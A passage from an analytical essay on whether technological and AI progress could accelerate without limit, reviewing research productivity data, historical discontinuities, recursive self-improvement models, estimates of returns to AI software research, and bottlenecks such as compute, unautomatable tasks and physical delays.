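The first row shows spectacular progress, but the fourth suggests that the field is running out of easy ideas. The last row is a real objection to the phrase "harder to find", because by that measure researchers have become enormously more productive. But the fourth row is the relevant one for judging whether progress will turn vertical, because that claim is about the growth rate.

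It also lets us estimate what would happen if the number of researchers stopped growing. Research productivity fell 18-fold while the number of transistors rose 3 million-fold, or about 13 percent per doubling. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling would therefore take about 14 percent longer than the last. If the first took two years, the sixth would take nearly four. This corresponds to a growth exponent p of about 0.8, so growth would slow but never reach a ceiling.

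The rising effort behind a steady trend can also take the form of growing production. Wright's law states that cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total production to date doubles. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* reports on a comparison across many industries in which Wright's law made the best predictions, with the assumption that cost falls steadily over time a close second. The two are hard to separate because they are equivalent when production grows exponentially, as Devendra Sahal explained in 1979. Exponential trends are surprisingly common, as MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* says, but under Wright's law a factory's steady trend would fade if the factory stopped expanding, because each doubling of its total output would take longer than the last.

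### Counting innovations

Other critics argue that innovation as a whole has been slowing for more than a century. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US naval weapons centre, made this case in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005). He took more than 7,000 events from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. Innovations per person peaked in 1873 and by 2005 had fallen to about seven a year for every billion people, the same as in 1600. His second measure, American patents per person, peaked in 1915.

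Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary, and John Smart, who studies accelerating change, argued that many modern innovations are hidden inside complicated products where a historian would not notice them. Dividing by population is also a problem. A one-volume history doesn't have room to give 2005 twelve times as many pages as 1600, even though twelve times as many people were alive. If it gives every recent year a similar number of entries, innovations per person will fall automatically as population grows.

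Even taken at face value, Huebner's figures suggest only that the average person contributes less than in 1873, not that progress has slowed. Because the population grew, the same yearly rate of seven innovations per billion people meant about four innovations in 1600 and about 45 in 2005. The decline per person agrees with Bloom and colleagues' findings but rests on much weaker data.

A newer dispute concerns whether research has become less original. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They scored a paper as more disruptive when later work cited it without citing the older papers it built on, as if it had replaced them, and as less disruptive when later work cited both. The average score for papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, though the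 number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same.

Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) traced most of the decline to faulty records. A paper with no recorded references automatically gets the highest possible score, and such gaps are more common in older data. When they removed those papers, the decline largely disappeared. Park's team replied that a decline remains after accounting for those papers. Papers also have more references than they used to, which by itself can lower the score. This is the weakest evidence on either side of whether technology is speeding up, because a change in citation habits doesn't affect the performance of a chip or a rocket.

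### How often progress jumps

A curve can rise steeply through a sudden jump as well as along a smooth trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantively updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier pace. For example, a technology that had improved by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years made 100 years of progress in five, which put it 95 years ahead of trend.

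Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. Twelve had a jump of more than a century's worth that was clearly outside what the earlier trend could have suggested. Ten events caused these larger jumps, including the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the intercontinental missile and the atomic bomb. Such jumps happened about once every thousand years in the average trend, but they accounted for 14 percent of all progress.

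These rates are too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, used looser definitions and found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. When AI Impacts sorted its trends by kind of measure, the rates differed widely.

| What the trend measures | Trends | Jumps of over 10 years, per trend | Jumps of over 100 years, per trend |
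|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| A technical quantity, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A single feature of a technology can jump easily because designers can maximize it at the expense of everything else. The German Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

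Thresholds can also turn steady progress into a jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that planes had been getting faster for years but could not set a transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they managed it in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liners. Anyone who had followed the range and speed of planes separately could have predicted the jump. The atomic bomb's jump came instead from a newly discovered physical process. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT for their weight, and the bomb raised that to 4,500 times.

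Grace finds no clear increase in the frequency of jumps since 1800, and seven of the nine clear jumps since 1900 happened by 1960. This is weaker evidence against acceleration than it seems. An advance counts as a jump only if it puts a technology a fixed number of years ahead of its earlier trend, which gets harder as the trend gets steeper. For a technology that doubles every two years, a century of progress is 50 doublings, or a factor of about a quadrillion. This method will therefore hardly ever detect a large jump in a technology that is already improving quickly.

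Jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those at least one change coincided with a jump. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, by 140 years' worth of progress. The record had been rising by 0.4 degrees a year, and afterward it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Progress can also stall after a jump. After the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

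One of the trends, the size of British warships, followed a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it. The ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola, compared with some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. It never filled its holds, ran at a loss and ended up laying telegraph cables. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

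## Asking whether a feedback loop can keep shortening the doublings

The size of British warships followed a hyperbola for a time, but nobody could have told from the curve when that would end. A trend is more likely to keep steepening if improvements in the technology speed up later ones. For AI, the proposed feedback loop is that better AI systems do more of the research that produces still better ones.

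### Good's argument and Solomonoff's arithmetic

Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. This argument covers one round of this loop. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Machines that design their successors may not keep improving at an ever faster pace, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose every machine designs 10 percent faster than its predecessor. If each new design takes 5 percent more work than the one before, designs arrive at ever shorter intervals. If each takes 20 percent more work, the intervals lengthen, even though machines do all the designing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Good's argument. AI that could replace every AI researcher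 might still not speed up progress indefinitely, since ideas may get harder to find or another input may run short.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, quantified this feedback loop. In the version that Toby Ord describes, computers double in speed every two years until AI takes over the research behind those doublings. The first doubling under AI takes two years and makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total time never exceeds four years, no matter how many doublings there are.

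Hans Moravec later found that slower improvement would also be enough. If the second generation of machines is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the fourth 16 times, the generations take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and 1.5 months, and the total never reaches 3.3 years, however many generations follow. If the later generations are only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast as the first, they take 1 year, 8 months and 6 months after the initial 2 years, and the total grows without limit.

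Both calculations assume that every generation takes the same amount of research. If each doubling needed twice as much research as the last, every doubling would still take two years, even though the researchers had doubled in speed each time. For the doublings to keep getting shorter, factories would also have to produce each new chip as soon as its design was ready. Partly for that reason, much recent work considers software alone. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas new hardware usually takes years.

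### The research equation

Charles Jones's model of research, published in 1995, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its central equation is

progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here progress is the speed at which technology improves, A is the present level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much efficiency research loses when more people work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). At β = 1, the growth rate for a team of fixed size halves each time the technology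 doubles.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth exponent p is 1 − β. If ideas get harder to find at all, p is below 1 and growth slows.

AI could make research labour grow with the technology itself. Let C be a fixed amount of computing power, and let A be the amount of research that one unit of it can do. Research labour is then L = C × A, and the equation becomes

progress = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

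The growth exponent is now 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates and the equation has a vertical asymptote. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows, though less than it would with a fixed human workforce.

For the whole economy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, following Bloom and colleagues. If AI labour rose in step with technology, these values would give a growth exponent of 1 + 0.75 − 2.4 = −0.65, and each doubling would take 2^1.65, or about 3.1, times as long as the last. After a first doubling of two years, the next three would take about 6, 20 and 62 years. With a fixed number of human researchers, the multiple would be 5.3 instead of 3.1. AI would therefore make progress faster than it would be with those researchers alone, but would not produce an explosion.

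For AI software, Chan and colleagues average the estimates from three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth exponent is therefore 1.39, and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how long better software takes to double the efficiency of AI training. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, and two months later the doublings would reach infinity.

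A λ of 1.40 is odd, though, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's λ is at most 1. If we lower λ to 1 and reduce β in proportion, to 0.72, each doubling takes 82 percent as long as the last, and progress takes 23 months to become ten times as fast. The ratio λ/β therefore determines whether growth accelerates, but the time progress takes to speed up also depends on the difference between λ and β.

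Neither case includes the jump in labour when AI first takes over research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. In one benchmark, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's systems.

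The leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, so the jump in labour could be large, but the jump in speed would probably be much smaller. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) expect software progress to become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a central estimate of 8. Such a jump would matter a great deal, but it would happen only once. Progress would keep accelerating afterward only if λ/β is above 1.

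### Estimates for AI software

People did nearly all AI research until recently, so the estimates of λ/β come from human research. When growth is steady, the added labour exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and technology doubles λ/β times for each doubling of labour, so researchers can estimate the ratio by comparing the two growth rates. The ratio can be high even where ideas are getting harder to find. In Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips, research effort doubled about 4 times between 1971 and 2014 while the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times, which gives a ratio of about 5.

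For AI software, the ratio seems to be much closer to 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied several fields, including computer vision and chess programs. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, summarizes their results as a ratio of about 1.25. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), calls their study the most detailed to date and reports that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but that the evidence is not conclusive.

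*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses counts of published papers to measure research labour in three fields. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely on the accelerating side. The ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error, are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Both include values at which the loop would slow down.

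They also tried a measure that combines OpenAI's staff and computing power. From 2022 to 2025, staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold. With two-thirds of the weight on computing, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year and training efficiency about threefold. These figures give a ratio of about 0.95, just below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues use similar data, in which research input and efficiency both triple each year, and get a ratio of 1.

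Counting papers leaves out the growth in computing power, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers, which would make the ratio too high. The figures for OpenAI leave out research done elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a neural network, and that idea drew heavily on work in computer vision. If outside research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, total research input grew by less than 3.2-fold a year and the true ratio is above 0.95. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

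Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They adjusted the historical data for limits on computing power and for AI becoming smarter, so their range partly reflects judgement. The limits on computing power could matter more than everything else in the estimate. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if extra labour can't make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, growth accelerates only if ideas get easier to find.

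AI systems doing research may also lose more than people do from working in parallel, because copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Evans (2026) writes that people already have a version of this problem, since ten thousand researchers who all adopt the same approach "do not probe the frontier in ten thousand directions". A value of λ estimated from human research could therefore be too high for an AI workforce.

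### More researchers or better ones

The equation treats a better AI system as equivalent to more copies of the old one. That may be reasonable for software that lets the same model run on half the computing power, but it doesn't capture improvements in what the model can do. Ho and Whitfill note that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world.

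Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the tasks instantly and people do the rest. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, it can become at most ten times as fast, even with people concentrating on the remaining tenth. Tadepalli assumes that faster work on some tasks can partly make up for slower work on others, which raises the limit to about 370 times. Research can't pass that limit, however efficient AI becomes, until AI can do more of the tasks.

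Capability isn't enough by itself either, because AI that can do more tasks with the same computing power and efficiency has to spread the same amount of labour over more of them. A software-driven explosion therefore requires improvements in both capability and efficiency to return more than the effort put into them.

Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22, and the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The threshold for both is 1. The capability estimate is less direct, because it relies on the growth of METR's time horizon and an assumption about how the lengths of research tasks vary. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations that allow for the uncertainty. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

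So the 49 percent mostly reflects uncertainty about one number, the rate at which efficiency improves. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli calculates that learning it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about an explosion, while learning all the other inputs exactly would remove 24 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues study the current loop, in which people still do much of the research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each AI model. Raising the score by one point takes algorithms that are about 15 percent more efficient. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself if that extra point also makes research about 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that it makes research 9 percent more productive, based on a speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported and that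 is probably too high. If that is right, the current loop is too weak to keep accelerating without more people or computing power, although they think it is getting stronger.

Software is also only one of several loops. AI can help design chips, and better AI can earn money that pays for more of them. Cunningham and colleagues explain how Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues worked out in 2026 how to combine such loops. Two loops that would each slow down alone can accelerate together if progress in one speeds up the other enough. This makes eventual acceleration more likely than the software estimates alone suggest. However, a loop that includes factories or company profits takes longer to complete than one that only changes software.

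### Research comes in rounds

Even if λ/β is above 1, the equation has another weakness. It treats research as a continuous flow in which every small improvement helps at once, but a developer has to design, train and deploy an AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. He compares the loop to the squeal of a microphone picking up a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to need modelling, but training a leading AI model can take three months or more.

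If no round can take less than a certain time, only a limited number of rounds fit into any given period. Each round adds a finite improvement, so the total improvement is finite too. A vertical asymptote requires the time per round to shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. The improvement per round can stay the same or even shrink, as long as the total has no limit.

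Shrinking doubling times are therefore not enough to make a quantity infinite by some date. If an AI system squared its ability in every six-month round, its ability would double faster and faster but stay finite on every date, like the quantity that squared itself every year.

Rounds can keep getting shorter and still may not produce an asymptote. The table compares a series in which each round is 20 percent shorter than the last with one in which the nth round takes 6/n months.

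| Round | Each 20% shorter | Six months divided by round number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.8 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 3.8 months | 2 months |
| 4 | 3.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 5 | 2.5 months | 1.2 months |
| All rounds together | 30 months | No limit |

The rounds in the right-hand column shrink much faster at first, but only those in the middle column add up to a finite time. Someone who had timed the first five rounds of each could easily misjudge which was approaching a vertical asymptote.

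### The effect of a minimum round

Suppose each round doubles the research ability of an AI system, the first round takes six months, and every later round is 20 percent shorter than the last. All the rounds together take 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months, at which point the system's ability becomes infinite. Now suppose that no round can take less than one month. The first eight rounds take about 25 months, the ninth takes just over a month, and every later round takes exactly one month.

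| Months from the start | Rounds always take 6 months | Rounds get 20% shorter, minimum 1 month | Rounds get 20% shorter, no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 times the start | 4 times | 4 times |
| 18 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 24 | 16 | 128 | 128 |
| 29 | 16 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| 30 | 32 | 8,192 | No value |
| 36 | 64 | 524,288 | No value |

The acceleration ends after about 25 months. The system then doubles once a month, which is ordinary exponential growth, but it improves 4,096-fold a year, compared with fourfold at the pace of the first round. The one-month minimum had no effect before then, so observers would have seen no sign of it in the record.

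Changing the minimum doubling time would affect how fast ability grows after the acceleration ends much more than when the acceleration ends. With a minimum of two months, the acceleration ends after about 20 months, and ability then grows 64-fold a year. With a minimum of one week, it ends after about 29 months, and ability then grows more than a quadrillion-fold a year.

Nobody has measured what the minimum would be for real AI research. Ord lists loops that range from decades, for a new way of printing chips, to seconds, for changes to the software around a model that gives it tools. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower parts improve too. In a 2025 analysis, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI systems that shorten their own training and, by Ord's account, did not expect such improvements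 to continue indefinitely either.

Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid long training runs. Developers can keep improving an existing model with further training, or they can make training more efficient so that a new model reaches a given level sooner. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time. But if it puts the whole gain into better models, the generation time stays the same.

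Ord's objection is a strong reason not to take the date of an asymptote literally, but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress. He thinks an explosion could begin at the pace of human research, speed up as AI takes over, settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off. The research equation could describe the middle of that process well even though it fails near the asymptote. In the example with the one-month minimum, it would describe the first 25 months, in which the system becomes 256 times as capable.

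The minimum also does little to help people respond in time. Once rounds take a month, twelve fit between one annual budget and the next. Progress could be too fast for institutions to keep up with even if it stopped accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further speedup, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that a software-driven explosion would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would squeeze in more than ten. Neither outcome requires a vertical asymptote. If progress stayed at three times its recent pace, AI would make six years' worth of progress in the two years it took to pass a law.

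## Asking what would flatten the curve

Even if a feedback loop's returns are high enough to make each doubling faster than the last, a lack of time, computing power or permission may still constrain growth. Some of these constraints lower the level that growth can reach, while others only slow it down.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, weighed nine objections to the idea that AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times its usual pace. They judged five of the objections unlikely to prevent such growth and the other four very unlikely to. Yet they put the chance of such growth this century at only about even, assuming that AI able to do most human work arrives. These judgements are consistent, because if nine independent obstacles each had a 7 percent chance of preventing such growth, the chance that none of them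 would is only about 50 percent. The obstacles are probably not independent, since AI clever enough to get round one could often get round others.

### Tasks that nobody can speed up

Suppose a company needs ten weeks to develop a product, nine for design and one for a safety test. If AI makes the design work instant, the test still takes a week. The company then develops products ten times as fast, and making AI better at design can't speed it up further.

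| Speed of design | Weeks per product | Speed of the whole process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.009 | 9.9 |
| No limit | 1 | 10 |

If design became ten times as fast every year, a chart of design speed would keep climbing, while a chart of finished products would be almost flat after the second year. The curve for AI capability can likewise steepen while the curve for economic output does not.

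In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to the whole economy. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarize their model, machines take over more and more tasks, but growth increasingly depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. An almost fully automated economy can therefore still grow only modestly, which helps explain why growth stayed steady during past automation. Under other conditions, when AI also automates research, the model produces accelerating growth or even a vertical asymptote.

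The tenfold limit assumes that every product needs design and testing in fixed proportions. Often people can make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily they can do so. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed. Below 1, a scarce input still limits output, and above 1 it doesn't. If people must do a share f of all tasks, everything else becomes free, and workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

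| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 16 | 128 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 20 | 89 | 400 | 36,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour in the United States. If people still do a tenth of tasks, that range gives limits from about 66-fold to 49 million-fold. The formula shows that a bottleneck matters, but these estimates are too rough to show how much.

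Some tasks may stay with people because customers want a person to do them. Chess programs beat every human player, for example, but audiences still watch human tournaments. Erdil and Besiroglu think such tasks make up 5 to 10 percent of the total. Even if the share were 25 percent and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.33, output would rise eightfold once the other tasks were automated and free. That counts as explosive growth if it happens in less than eight years. They concede that "free" is a strong assumption. By their estimate, all the computers in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

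The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions and AI automates one percentage point of all tasks each year, output grows 1 percent in the first year, 2 percent a year when half the tasks are automated, 11 percent when nine-tenths are, and 100 percent in the year the share rises from 98 to 99 percent. Output follows a hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2, so automating the remaining tasks at a steady pace can itself produce a vertical asymptote.

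Partly for this reason, Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that slow automation would prevent explosive growth. They consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible wait between AI's first large economic effects and full automation. But their argument depends on AI eventually doing the last tasks, which lower the ceiling on growth until then. They name general-purpose robotics as one task that might take very long to automate.

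### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) asked whether cheap computing could make the whole economy accelerate. His answer depends on how easily computing can replace labour, energy and materials, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution (σ), because "the economy does not run on bits alone". If σ is above 1, businesses keep replacing other inputs with computing, and growth speeds up without limit. With σ below 1, computing's share of costs shrinks towards zero as it gets cheaper, and further improvements in it add little to growth.

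In one simulation, Nordhaus set σ at 1.25, kept the number of workers constant and let information technology improve by 10 percent a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. But output in his formula follows a double exponential, which has no vertical asymptote. He used growth above 20 percent a year as the threshold for estimating when a "singularity" might come.

He then listed what an economy heading that way should look like and checked American data up to about 2015.

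| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, and not reliably above or below it | Unclear |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | No |
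| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, especially intellectual property | Yes |
| Industries outside information technology show hidden gains | No broad rise in their productivity | No |

Two of the six tests pointed towards a singularity, and both put it roughly a century away or more. Those dates are less reliable than the tests. Nordhaus got the date for capital's share by extending its recent rise in a straight line until it reached 80 percent around 2100, but a straight line assumes a constant rate of increase, so it is poorly suited to dating an acceleration.

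Since then, the quantity in his fifth test has had a strong push. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are investing more, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Productivity seems to have changed much less. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

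AI sped up over much of this time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than it did before. Unmeasured output is unlikely to explain the contrast. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.

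Cunningham and colleagues offer a better explanation. To drive the feedback loop in AI research, AI must be good at that research, but it doesn't need to be good at other work, such as running a hospital. Progress may be fastest on work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, and much slower on work without clear answers. The same problem can arise within AI research. For instance, if a program already uses a chip at half its theoretical efficiency, AI can at most double the program's speed. Automating that kind of work would produce a spurt of growth that ends when the easy gains run out.

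### Too few computers for the experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so if a company had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them might have to wait for results. Tadepalli's simulations, in which progress kept accelerating 49 percent of the time, don't include this limit. Neither does the calculation by Chan and colleagues in which progress becomes ten times as fast.

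*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) calculates how fast AI software could improve with unlimited research labour and fixed computing power. It assumes that labour and computing power contribute equally at the start.

| σ between research labour and computing power | Highest possible speed of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times the present pace |
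| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | No limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI, whom Davidson quotes, cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that a value this low would end a software-driven explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide to AI research. In the data behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Given time, firms also reorganize to use whatever they have plenty of, and long-run estimates of σ are closer to 1. The estimates also leave out the gains from cleverer workers. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best.

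He therefore expects σ to be between 0.83 and 1, which means limited computing power would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone could, within a year, improve AI training as much as 100,000 times more computing power would. His objections to the manufacturing figure are good, but his own range comes largely from conversations with AI researchers rather than measurements.

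Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose during this period while computing became much cheaper. If the companies responded by shifting their spending strongly towards computing, labour and computing are good substitutes. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, far above the threshold of 1.

They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than computing power as such. Because those models grew so quickly, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

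The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, which in effect means that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. Getting the ratio wrong wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

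Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds, in support of an explosion, that better algorithms have made experiments more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. This doesn't help if the experiments must keep pace with the largest models, because better algorithms make those models more powerful too. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments shrank over ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. That is strong evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against 0.7, because the number of researchers was growing at the same time.

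Small experiments may also miss many of the gains that appear at large scale. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for training language models improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. If so, automated researchers might find excellent algorithms that need more computing power than anyone yet has. But developers may have favoured such algorithms only because they expected more chips, and might have found others if the supply had been fixed.

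Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could learn more by giving randomly chosen teams extra researchers, extra computing power or both. Ho and Whitfill also call for experiments, because both sides rely on shaky data. For now, with the dispute unresolved, the early stages of an explosion remain possible and the later stages are less likely. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits how fast progress can go, and building more chips raises that limit.

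### Time in factories and laboratories

Building more chips and power stations takes time, as do clinical trials and most other physical work. Long training runs also limit how quickly one generation of software can follow another.

Such delays slow growth without lowering its ceiling. Suppose the world's factories make enough equipment each year to build as many new factories as already exist. If new factories could start work at once, their number would double about every eight months. If each took three years to build, the number would double about every two years, which is still growth of 42 percent a year.

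Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion from history. China's economy grew about 10 percent a year for long periods and about 15 percent at its fastest, so explosive growth would require factories and infrastructure to expand only about twice as fast as they did then. They also note that only about 1.5 percent of the Earth's habitable land is built up, and that sunlight delivers about a thousand times the energy people use. If land and energy use rose in proportion to output, output could grow 30 percent a year for about 16 years before running out of land and about 27 before running out of energy.

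Their case that AI workers could multiply quickly is less secure. They estimate that computers equal to one human brain would cost about $15,000, which is roughly the most their model allows for explosive growth in an economy that invests a fifth of its income. If the brain does ten times as many calculations as they assume, the computers were far too expensive at 2023 prices. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years, the cost would fall to the required level in about eight years, but robots would add to it.

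Physical delays can make fast change harder to handle when they slow the response more than the threat. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

### Running out of discoveries

François Chollet argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate. In his view, each discovery makes the next one harder, so science advances linearly even though the numbers of scientists and computers grow exponentially. He observed that nobody understood physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940.

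To support this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, all with the same amount of effort available, and each picks the most valuable remaining discoveries they can make with it. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

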